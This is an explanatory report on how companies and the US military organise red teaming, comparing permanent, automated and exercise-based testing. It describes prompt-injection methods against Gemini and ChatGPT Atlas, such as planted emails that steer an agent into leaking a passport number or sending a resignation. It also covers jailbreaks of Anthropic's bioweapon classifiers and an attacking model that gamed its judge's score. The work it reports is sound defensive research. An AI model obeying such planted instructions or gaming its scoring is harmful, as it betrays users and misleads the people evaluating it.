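After release, Microsoft relies heavily on monitoring, incident response and reports from outsiders. Its 2026 report describes these separately from the AI Red Team's operations. In one case, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entries in a customer's audit log, the record of who did what. Another logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security logs for signs of an attack. It found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the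 logging fault.

Microsoft does not say whether the red team had examined that feature, so we can't tell whether the team overlooked something it should have found. But the example does show that a company with a permanent red team still has to decide separately whether to test its live products. To do both, it has to reserve some of the team's time for products that people are already using.

### One name for two jobs

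Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team studies what the most advanced AI models mean for national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous systems. The team has entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people, and Claude often finished in the top quarter. In other experiments, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and helped staff program a robot dog.

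The team has also had Claude search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser for weaknesses and then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them. This showed what somebody with Claude might be able to do to other people's software. That is important to know before releasing a model, but it doesn't show whether a customer's Claude agent will obey a hostile instruction in an email.

In March 2026, Anthropic moved the red team into its new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute also includes teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. The red team therefore now works alongside researchers rather than the engineers who ship Claude. That could make it easier for the team to publish an awkward result but harder to get a product changed.

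At Microsoft's AI Red Team, Westerhoff is responsible for attacks on products and for tests of whether models have dangerous capabilities, and the results inform the company's most senior executives. Ray describes the team as separate from the people who build the technology. None of this establishes who sets the team's budget or who can overrule it, which matter more than its place on an organisation chart.

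CSO Online also lists dedicated AI red teams at Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Readers can't tell from the name alone which of the two jobs each team does, or whether it keeps testing a product after release. Comparing the teams requires knowing what each one attacks, when, and who has to respond to its findings.

### What a company gains by keeping the team

One advantage of a permanent red team is that it can keep checking whether old faults have returned. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool that its red team had built and the company had already used internally. Engineers describe an attack once, and the tool repeats it automatically whenever the product's code changes, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* explains. Programmers call this regression testing. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says that the tests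 can come from red team findings or real incidents. The company has used RAMPART to do a week of vulnerability testing in hours, according to SC Media's *Microsoft releases new AI red teaming tools for developers*.

Such tests are less conclusive for AI than for ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne told CSO Online that an attack might work only once in 100 attempts. If each attempt is independent, a test that tries such an attack ten times will miss it about 90% of the time. Engineers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A team that can run tests for months therefore has an advantage over one that has only a few days.

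A company can keep old tests without a permanent red team, as OpenAI's automated tests from the DALL-E 3 exercise show. A permanent team adds people who remember why a test exists and can change it when the product changes.

The members of a permanent red team may be more useful than their collection of attacks. When GPT-4 arrived, the attacks that Siva Kumar's team had developed for earlier systems stopped working. "We had to retool completely," he told CSO Online. But the company still had a group whose job was to invent new attacks.

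Permanent staff can also get to know a system before the product is finished. Microsoft's experts tested the underlying GPT-4 model before the company developed Bing Chat, its AI search assistant. Dozens of specialists then spent hundreds of hours testing the assistant itself before release, according to Microsoft. Knowing how the model behaves on its own makes it easier to tell whether a fault comes from the model or from what engineers built around it.

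The earlier the team is involved, the more it can change. If an engineer learns during the design stage that an email agent might follow a stranger's instructions, they can limit what the agent is allowed to send, whereas a week before launch they may only have time to add a filter. Contractors could give this advice too, but the company would have to hire them before it knew exactly what it was building, and let them see its plans.

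### What it costs

A permanent team needs specialists all year, including some whose expertise may apply to only a few products. Microsoft can use a bioweapons expert on one model after another, but a company with a single customer service bot probably can't. Pete Bryan, the technical lead of Microsoft's team, accepts that not every organisation will have a specialist AI red team, but he thinks every organisation that uses AI needs to understand its risks.

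A permanent team can also focus too narrowly on one kind of attacker. In 2019, Siva Kumar would have described the job as imitating hostile states and other sophisticated attackers. Since then, curious users with no special training have found many of the most important jailbreaks, and the team now also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". Microsoft widened its view partly by bringing in Poursabzi's researchers, who had started with different questions. A team that recruits only people like its existing members might get better only at finding the same kinds of problems.

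Gaps in language coverage are harder to fix. The team's members spoke 17 languages between them in 2024, which leaves out most of the world's languages. The team tested the original Phi-3 models only in English, and it needed fluent speakers to test Phi-3.5-MoE in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* says that safety training in English may work less well in languages with less training data, which the team did not test extensively. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, from July 2026, says that no single internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and expertise the work requires, and announces an alliance with outside specialists to fill some of the gaps.

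## Can automated attackers make red teaming continuous?

A permanent human team can attack only a small share of what a large company releases and cannot repeat its tests every time an engineer changes a prompt. Automated red teaming uses AI models or other programs to generate, run and improve attacks, so testing can continue overnight and restart after every update. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have described such systems.

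### How the loop works

In the hypothetical shop whose assistant reads product reviews and can issue refunds, an attacking model writes a review containing a planted instruction. The assistant reads it while answering a customer's question. A judge, which may be a simple program or another AI model, checks whether the assistant issued a refund that nobody had requested, and scores the attempt. The attacking model then uses its previous attempt, the assistant's response and the score to try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into four steps: propose, score, select and update. It treats human red teaming as the same loop with a person running it.

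An automated attacker learns little from a judge that reports only success or failure, because all failed attempts get the same score, however close they came. In one system that Nasr and colleagues built, a second model therefore rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and the attacker also saw the target's responses. The system kept its best attempts, and some that differed from them, as starting points for new ones. Another system used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to write more of the kind of text that had scored well.

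Engineers can pair a successful attack with the response the target should have given, and train the next version on the pair. They can also store the attack and run it against every later version as a regression test, like those in Microsoft's RAMPART. Once the target has changed, they have to run the automated attacker again to look for new attacks.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Staff found the first successful prompt injections by hand, but manual testing could not keep up because Gemini's responses varied between attempts and new versions arrived quickly.

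In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. An attacker wrote that email to make Gemini send out the user's passport number. The attacker knows neither the number nor what the user and Gemini have discussed, so the same text has to work on many different people. The attacker wants the text *x* that maximises E[A(M(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]. Here *u* is what the user has written, *d* is the private data and M is Gemini's response. A is 1 if that response sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the users the attacker might reach. Nobody can calculate that average, so the team estimated it from 2,000 invented conversations per scenario, holding some back to test the finished attacks.

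The team used three main methods to find such texts:

- In Actor-Critic, one model suggests texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply.
- Beam Search adds random fragments to a text and keeps those that raise that probability.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only Gemini's responses, and drops the less promising lines of attack as it goes.

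A highly successful attack text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce. A fourth method turned the best attacks into many thousands of variants. The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on responses to these variants in which Gemini ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after that training.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
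|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New TAP attack by email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New TAP attack by calendar invitation | 100% | 94.6% |
| New Actor-Critic attack by email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| New Actor-Critic attack by calendar invitation | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| New Beam Search attack by email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| New Beam Search attack by calendar invitation | 98.6% | 0% |

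The training cut the average success rate of the six new attacks by about 47 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 still matched other leading models on a public ranking of general ability. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning only the stored attacks would have made the model look much safer than it was. The worst result came from the calendar, a tool the team had left out of the training examples to test whether the training would generalize.

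Telling Gemini 2.5 in the prompt not to reveal private information cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. This fix is easy to apply, but it could also stop the assistant from sharing data when the user wants it to. The tests covered the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so attacks on real users should succeed less often.

The team has tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became far more capable, but their resistance to prompt injection did not improve as much, and some became easier to attack as they got better at following instructions. A company therefore cannot assume that an old result holds for a new model, even if the new model is better in every other respect.

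This is good evidence that a continuous programme can change a product, because the team trained Gemini directly on the attacks. It is weaker evidence that Gemini resists attacks in general, because the team tested it with the same few methods used in training. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used a different search method on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same generation. It succeeded in all 80 test cases for AI agents, typically after 13 queries.

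### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

The Gemini result was not an isolated case. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose attacking program not adapted to the defence.

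Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One defence, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of attacks from a standard list, but the adaptive search got past it 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks got past a filter called PIGuard less often, 71% of the time, but the filter also cut the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

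The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to defeat. These figures therefore don't mean that nine in ten criminals would succeed. A company that aims, as Microsoft does, to make attacks too expensive also needs to know how hard its defences are to defeat.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which lets us compare people with the automated search on 29 shared scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This favours the people because hundreds of them could try a scenario independently, while the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

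In October 2025, a crowd of people could still find attacks that a good automated system missed, although the system was competitive with a determined individual. Nasr and colleagues advised companies to keep using human red teams and to tell those teams exactly which defences they faced.

### OpenAI's trained attacker for Atlas

OpenAI has used an automated attacker on a deployed product, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and navigate for the user. Atlas came out in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that month that members of the public had posted working prompt injections, including one that could put a malicious link on the user's clipboard.

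OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes the company's automated attacker, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to look for prompt injections. Before committing to an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would react and returns the agent's complete reasoning and actions. The attacker can use this feedback to revise the draft several times.

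The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. Earlier automated systems had mostly produced simpler failures, such as making a model print a particular phrase. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders.

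OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. When the company sees a new technique in a real attack, it can have the automated attacker imitate that technique and look for variations.

In this case, red teaming continued after release and led to a repair. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after the repair, so it is hard to judge how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI also does not say how long the repair took. The company expects the work to go on indefinitely because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) noted that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

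The simulator gives OpenAI's own attacker an advantage over criminals and most contractors, because OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outside users. That is a reason to do this work inside the company, though a company can choose to share this kind of advantage with outsiders. Anthropic, for example, let American and British government testers see the scores its safeguards assigned to their attacks, which helped the testers refine them.

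### Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounties

The most direct comparison between automated attackers and people comes from Anthropic's work on the classifiers that protect Claude against misuse for biological weapons. These are separate systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trained the first generation on artificial examples based on written rules, which might allow help with chemistry homework but not with making a banned chemical. That generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

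People have found the later classifiers hard to beat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming against an improved version, in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

By May 2026, Anthropic had set a red teaming goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with deadlines. It wanted to have a method by 1 January 2027 that would outperform the combined work of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal.

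Anthropic had run bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September. It then compared the results with those of an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, all of which it had used in its products. For each of the 24 pairings of a question with a classifier, it compared the system's result with the best submission from any human participant. The system won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

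Anthropic published a longer account on 13 November and named the system Anvil. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) summarised it the same day in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs on Claude, so Anthropic is using its own model to attack that model's safeguards. The company also tried it on two other problems. In cybersecurity, Anvil got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In a test of whether a model would leak its private reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

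### How much the 23 wins prove

The 23 wins and no losses are unlikely to be luck, even though the pairings are not fully independent (each question appears three times). Anthropic's admission that a machine can defeat its safeguards within two days is also easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company. But beating a bug bounty may be easier than it sounds.

According to 智东西, participants in one of the biological bounties worked for a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions, weaker ones for three more, and apparently none for the other four. An automated system would have needed only a partial success to beat them on those four. The 430 hours amount to less than eleven weeks of full-time work for one person, so the comparison of "24 to 48 hours" with "weeks to months" is one of elapsed time. It doesn't show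 how much human effort two days of Anvil can replace, or how much computing those two days require.

A bounty also differs from an exercise that a company commissions from experts, because its participants decide how much time to spend and most are paid only if they find something. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity specialists, who learned how to get around the model's restrictions and could judge whether its answers were dangerous. Government testers have worked with the company for longer periods, with daily contact at critical stages, and Anthropic says this sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses. A team like that, with the same information as Anvil, would be a tougher opponent than bounty participants. The test for leaked reasoning used human experts, but it measured how many requests they made, and a person who makes more requests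 than a machine may still find something the machine misses.

The biological comparison covers only one kind of safeguard. Before Anvil started, people had to decide which steps towards a biological weapon mattered most, write the eight questions, and define what a dangerous answer would contain. The October announcement doesn't say whether Anvil had more information about how the classifiers worked than the bounty participants did, whether it could learn from their submissions, or whether any single attack worked on all eight questions. The last point matters because a general jailbreak would help a would-be attacker through a whole project.

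Anthropic also chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. Its test was whether the automated findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, which leaves room for judgement. The evidence from different companies is also less independent than it looks, because Chawin Sitawarin helped to write the Gemini paper, worked on the search method for *The Attacker Moves Second* and is one of the first three authors of Anthropic's post about Anvil.

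Speed still matters because a company can repeat a two-day test many times a year, but cannot run a seven-week bounty after every change to a classifier. The ten business days Anthropic gave outside evaluators for Mythos 5.1 would have allowed several runs, with repairs in between. It is unclear whether engineers can make repairs that quickly, and the October announcement does not include the number of Anvil's findings that Anthropic had fixed.

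### What automation leaves to people

An automated attacker needs a score, so somebody has to know what to measure before it can start. In the Gemini tests, a program could check whether the model had sent a passport number to the wrong address. Nobody had written an equivalent check for sycophancy before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and uneasy testers gave the first warning. Once people have described a problem, an automated system can search for more examples of it, as OpenAI's later tests for sycophancy presumably do.

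People also have to notice when the attacker is working on the wrong part of the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that involved no jailbreak. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking of dangerous biological content for Anthropic's contractors. It had also switched off logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. An attacker could spend all year improving its jailbreaks against the classifier without discovering that some people faced no classifier. Automation became useful again after the discovery, when Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent during the affected period.

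Judging severity is difficult to automate completely. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The high score was almost useless as a measure of the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such tricks. They also needed human judges in their competition, because the automatic scoring was sometimes wrong and participants appealed. Shi and colleagues had a related problem with near misses. Gemini would sometimes send the attacker an email containing "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the passport number, and their AI judge could not reliably tell whether that was progress.

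Those cases had a right answer that a person could look up. The danger of an answer to a biological question is harder to judge, because one that sounds alarming may be wrong and one that looks dull may give an expert the missing step. An AI judge can apply criteria that specialists have written, and as models improve it may apply them better than most people. The specialists still have to check that the criteria match real danger, especially when a new model starts giving kinds of answers that they didn't anticipate.

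Knowledge of a trade or a culture matters for similar reasons. Many of the successful prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters could not catch them without also blocking more legitimate messages. Whether a request to delete a file is routine or suspicious depends on how a particular office works. A payroll clerk might immediately spot a request that no real colleague would make. Likewise, a model can produce insults in dozens of languages, but judging which ones would start a fight in a particular place takes someone who knows that place.

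A company that automates its attacks therefore still needs people to choose the targets, maintain the scoring and examine surprising results. This work is harder to do with people hired for a few weeks at a time, because the target and the attacker both keep changing. The Gemini programme depended on staff who could write new attacks, build realistic test conversations and get the results into the next round of training. The loop also keeps adding to a store of working attacks, some of which could help to make a weapon. Anthropic warned in 2023 that automated tests built on experts' knowledge in this field would need strong security and trusted partners. Those requirements make it harder to pass the work from one contractor to the next.

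## Do attackers who stay longer find more?

Automated attackers make it cheap to keep testing, but a company still needs to know whether the extra time exposes weaknesses that a short exercise would miss. The US Defense Department provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. For more than a decade, its red teams attacked military computer networks mainly during training exercises lasting a week or two. Starting in 2014, some commands let them attack all year.

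Most of the evidence comes from one Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It oversees tests of whether weapons and networks would work in real operations, and it publishes an annual report.

### Permission to attack all year

In fiscal year 2003, Congress ordered DOT&E to assess the network security of the combatant commands annually. Each command runs American military operations in one region, such as the Pacific, or of one kind, such as transport. DOT&E put red teams into the commands' large training exercises. The officers in charge seldom let a red team go as far as a serious enemy would because, according to DOT&E, they feared that cyberattacks would distract from the exercises' many other goals or even prevent the exercises from achieving them. In 2014, the teams could usually break in and steal information, but could not use it against the forces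 taking part.

In 2013, DOT&E and Pacific Command agreed that testing once a year was no longer good enough. According to DOT&E, they instead planned a series of smaller events leading up to a major exercise, with a continuing opponent called the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force.

The opponent first needed permission. A red team may attack a live military network only under "ground rules", which give it the authority to operate there. Officials used to draw up separate rules for each event, network and red team, and the paperwork delayed tests and exercises. Standing ground rules replaced all this with one continuing permission. According to DOT&E, Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved such rules in fiscal year 2014, which ended that September, and Northern Command agreed to join the next year. (The following year's report puts Pacific Command's approval in fiscal 2015.)

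The force was a new arrangement for existing red teams, which an Army office managed day to day. Those teams were also in heavy demand for exercises and weapons tests, so the force had permanent permission but no guarantee that people would always be available to use it.

### What months inside a network made possible

Dwell time is how long an attacker can work inside a system. A team with one week has to get in quickly and use whatever it finds. A team with several months can study the network first and choose a quiet way in, such as a stolen password. It can then give itself more permissions, move from one machine to the next, and wait.

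Patience helps attackers because a careful intruder is hard to tell from a member of staff. The military's red teams preferred to log in with stolen passwords and use the administrators' own software, and most defenders had no tool that could detect this. DOT&E's fiscal year 2017 chapter, *Cybersecurity*, reports that defenders caught the red teams much more often when the teams had to bring in unauthorised tools. It also found that persistent attackers could learn a great deal about a command's missions and plans. An attacker can use that knowledge to work out which of many weak machines matter.

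The year-round teams also found problems that arose between exercises. In fiscal 2015, working outside any exercise, they found an important weakness in networks that supported Pacific Command. In 2020, when the pandemic sent staff home, the department hurriedly introduced a new system for remote work. DOT&E reports that the teams found configuration faults in it that could have let an enemy into the commands' unclassified networks. The department's chief information officer then issued instructions for fixing them. The pandemic had cancelled or postponed many of that year's other tests, so a team that relied on scheduled exercises might have reached the new system much later.

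The largest operation that DOT&E has described in public took place in fiscal 2023. Over about six months, three red teams worked on many networks in several parts of the world, choosing their targets using real intelligence. The operation supported two exercises that Indo-Pacific Command (formerly Pacific Command) and Transportation Command ran together. In such operations, the year-round teams get into the networks beforehand and hand over their access to the teams that play the enemy, so the short exercise starts with the access a patient attacker would already have.

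DOT&E made its main claim for year-round teams in its fiscal 2016 report. It stated that they had found serious weaknesses that were missed in "more than a decade of short-duration, less realistic exercise events", and that the weaknesses had been quickly dealt with. A year later, it compared teams working in the same period and reported that those with more time to plan and carry out their attacks "often found more vulnerabilities" and better understood how the weaknesses would affect military operations.

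### How much was due to time?

According to the 2016 claim, the earlier exercises were both shorter and less realistic. Some of the restrictions probably made little difference to what the teams found. A team forbidden to shut down a server, for example, can still find a way in. But a team that may not touch the network until the first morning of the exercise will miss weaknesses that take weeks of study to find. The standing ground rules both lifted that restriction and gave teams more time, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

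The year-round teams also had better help, because DOT&E arranged for developers of advanced attack tools and other specialists to support them. During one exercise in fiscal 2015, the team used tools from two developers to get past defences that had been blocking it. A short exercise with the same tools might have found some of the same weaknesses.

"More than a decade" also suggests more testing than took place. A command that held a one- to two-week exercise each year would have faced only 10 to 20 weeks of attack in ten years. A team working continuously would pass that total in less than five months. The comparison may therefore show only that attackers find more weaknesses when they spend more hours attacking. A finding that attackers discover more in 20 consecutive weeks than in 20 weeks spread over ten years would be more surprising, and more useful to a company deciding how to spend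 a fixed budget. Networks also change, so some weaknesses that the year-round teams found may not have existed during the earlier exercises.

DOT&E was also judging its own programme. It created the force, paid for its work, and in the same 2016 report urged every command to use it. However, it had also sponsored the red teams and assessments in the commands' exercises, so it was criticising part of its own earlier work, and it later published unflattering facts about the year-round programme. A bigger problem is that it put the details in a classified report, so outsiders don't know how many weaknesses the teams found, how serious they were, or how many a normal exercise would have caught the following year.

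A fair test would give equally skilled teams the same rules, tools and total hours on similar networks, and vary only whether they worked in one long stretch or several short ones. The 2017 comparison comes closer than the 2016 one, but DOT&E published no numbers and did not say how it decided which teams got more time.

The military evidence is still good enough to show that repeated short exercises can miss serious weaknesses for years. The problem could plausibly grow, because better defences call for longer tests. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E increasingly saw an Army red team need extra time to reach its objectives, partly because the defences had improved. Better defences also called for longer tests when the UK's AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks. DOT&E repeatedly warned that unrealistic exercises could give commanders false confidence.

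How well this carries over to AI depends on the product. An attacker can't leave anything behind in a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, so more time mainly helps them learn how the model responds. An agent with a memory, a mailbox and access to company files is more like a military network. An attacker could plant an instruction in its memory and wait to use it until somebody gives the agent new powers. A two-week exercise could easily end before that happened.

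### Year-round permission, part-time staff

The programme soon ran short of people. By 2016, demand for the military's red teams had more than doubled in a few years, while private companies were hiring away the teams' best operators with higher pay and a more relaxed working life. In fiscal 2018, the Army's red team alone took part in more than 200 events. DOT&E found that the best teams were overworked and had little time to develop new tools, and some assessments went ahead without any red team. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 *Cyber Assessments* reports a widening gap between the capabilities of these teams and those of hostile states.

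In fiscal 2021, DOT&E paid for year-round operations at six commands. Its chapter for that year, *Cyber Assessment Program*, describes the work as more "part-time" than persistent because there were too few planners and operators. Requests for more of this work continued, including for the networks behind America's missile defences.

Each assessment cost little by military standards. A large exercise typically cost between $8 million and $18 million in 2020, and DOT&E's assessment of it, including the red team, generally added $400,000 to $800,000. Expertise was harder to get than money. Among other remedies, DOT&E proposed automation, which it hoped would make up for some of the missing people and allow continuous testing. In 2023 it was still looking for suitable tools and thought some of them might use AI.

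By then the programme had partly recovered. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, from fiscal 2023, reports that three red teams supported seven commands, with more careful planning. DOT&E intended eventually to offer every command support for its main missions once a year. This would reach more commands, but it would be more limited than attacking each command's networks all year. The red teams had also lost many experienced operators, and DOT&E expected replacing them to take many years.

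In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The order removed nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a campaign group that opposes the cuts, puts the loss at more than half the staff.

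GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the reorganised office had less capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapons programmes on its list.

Those findings are about weapons testing, so they don't show how much the year-round red teams lost. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) still describes the cyber assessment programme that runs these teams as active and working with Cyber Command. The attackers mostly belong to the Army, the Air Force and other parts of the military, so cuts at DOT&E don't directly remove them. But DOT&E plans and pays for their year-round work. Congress originally required assessments only during major exercises, and DOT&E added the year-round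 force on its own initiative, so that force could be more exposed to cuts than the exercise assessments if the office has to fall back on its legal duties.

### Finding a weakness is not fixing it

Because the military red teams kept finding weaknesses that DOT&E had already reported, DOT&E added a "fix" phase to its assessments in fiscal 2014. Advisers explained to a command's staff what each weakness could lead to, how to deal with it and whom to ask for help. In the full routine, which became known as "find-fix-verify", a red team finds a weakness, the people responsible for the network repair it with the advisers' help, and independent assessors check that the repair works.

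After the year-round teams found a weakness at Pacific Command in 2015, they gave the people in charge of the network the technical details, explained what an enemy could do, helped work out a solution, and later confirmed that the weakness was gone. In fiscal 2018, another major command repaired every weakness found in an assessment within 60 days, and the assessors verified the repairs.

DOT&E called the year-round version of this routine the fastest and most effective way to improve security. But the 60-day case may have succeeded because the command's leaders had reported the problem to their own superiors and made the repairs a top priority. A temporary team could have found the same weaknesses and come back two months later to check the repairs. A permanent team makes the return visit easier to arrange, but it can't force anyone to do the repairs.

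Without that pressure, weaknesses tend to last. In fiscal 2015, assessors kept finding the same four kinds in weapons tests and in exercises:

- passwords and other credentials that people had exposed or managed badly
- systems that did not follow the required settings
- software without the available security updates
- services and trusted connections that gave an attacker a way in

None of these was new or mysterious, and two years later DOT&E was still reporting serious weaknesses caused by missing updates and wrong settings. Fixing only some weaknesses can also help less than it seems to. In fiscal 2014, the networks met more than 85% of the relevant security standards, but red teams still got in, because one weak password can be enough.

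Auditors outside DOT&E have found the same problem. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a test in which only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been corrected, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system again. That was one weapon system, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. A broader follow-up audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General in March 2020 found that parts of the department did not consistently repair the weaknesses that red teams had reported, or enter the unrepaired ones in the plans meant to track them.

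These audits make it harder to judge a red team by how many weaknesses it finds. A team that accurately reports the same 19 weaknesses every year will look busy, but the system will be no safer.

### An invented example with numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the length of testing, blind spots and repairs interact. Suppose engineers keep changing an AI product and introduce four new flaws a month, or 48 a year.

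The company first relies on one exercise a year, which catches 80% of the flaws present at the time. After a few years, the number of open flaws settles into a yearly cycle. It is 60 just before each exercise, drops to 12 when the testers find 48, and climbs back to 60 as 48 new flaws appear over the next year. The average over the year is 36. More generally, if *n* flaws appear between exercises and each exercise catches a share *c* of those present, the average number open is *n*(1/*c* − 1/2).

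The company then sets up a permanent team, which finds each flaw a month after it appears. Four flaws appear each month, so about four are open at any time. But suppose the team never notices a tenth of the flaws, perhaps because it has come to share the product team's assumptions. Only 3.6 of the flaws it can notice are then open at any time, but the flaws it misses build up by 4.8 a year. In total, 8.4 flaws are open after one year and 27.6 after five. If nothing changes, the total passes the yearly exercise's average after six years and nine months.

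Finally, the company keeps the permanent team and adds a yearly exercise by outsiders, who catch 80% of the flaws in the team's blind spot. The number of flaws left there now varies between 1.2 and 6, with an average of 3.6. Adding the 3.6 that the permanent team is still looking for gives an average total of 7.2, which no longer grows.

| Arrangement | Open flaws |
|---|---|
| One exercise a year | 36 on average (12 just after it, 60 just before) |
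| The same exercise every three months | 9 on average (3 just after it, 15 just before) |
| Permanent team that can find every flaw | 4 |
| Permanent team that misses a tenth | 8.4 after one year, 27.6 after five |
| The same permanent team and a yearly outside exercise | 7.2 on average |

The second row shows that much of the benefit comes from testing more often, which a company can do without a permanent team. That row assumes, however, that every short exercise catches 80% of the flaws. If some flaws take months to find, as the Pentagon's experience suggests, short exercises will keep missing them, and they will accumulate like those in the permanent team's blind spot.

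The example makes several other assumptions:

- Flaws appear at a steady rate and are equally serious.
- The permanent team starts with no hidden flaws.
- The outsiders do not share its blind spot.
- Engineers repair every flaw the moment somebody finds it, without creating new ones.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If each repair takes three months, another 12 flaws will be open on average, whoever finds them. The yearly exercise then leaves 48 flaws open, and the permanent team without a blind spot leaves 16. The difference is still 32, but the company already knows about 12 of the permanent team's 16.

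If engineers never repair half of the flaws reported to them, known flaws accumulate without limit, at 24 a year under either arrangement. After two years there are 48, more than the 32 that the company avoided by replacing its yearly exercise with a permanent team.

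## What do purple teaming and the rules for banks add?

A red team that only writes reports can't make anyone act on them, and known weaknesses may pile up faster than engineers repair them. To address this, purple teaming has attackers and defenders work through an attack together, so that they can see each weakness, repair it and test it again. European law now requires many large banks to do purple teaming after a secret attack that lasts at least 12 weeks.

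### One purple-team session

Suppose testers secretly attack a bank. They find a password in a spreadsheet on a shared drive, use it to log in to a server, and copy customer records without being stopped. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders repeat the attack together, one step at a time.

First, a tester opens the spreadsheet. The defenders look for a trace of this and find none, because the shared drive doesn't record who reads a file. Next, the tester logs in to the server. The login appears in the server's log, but no alarm goes off, because nobody had set the monitoring software to flag logins to that account from any machine except the one meant to use it. Then the tester copies the records, and an alarm goes off. The defenders discover that it also went off during the secret attack, but an analyst assumed a routine backup had triggered it and closed it.

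The theft therefore depended on three faults, each of which needs its own repair. The defenders start by writing a new alarm for the login, and it goes off when the tester logs in again. The tester then tries the same password from the machine that makes the backups. The alarm doesn't go off, because the defenders had exempted that machine. They narrow the exemption, and the tester tries again. The defenders also leave the alarm running for a few days to see how often honest staff set it off.

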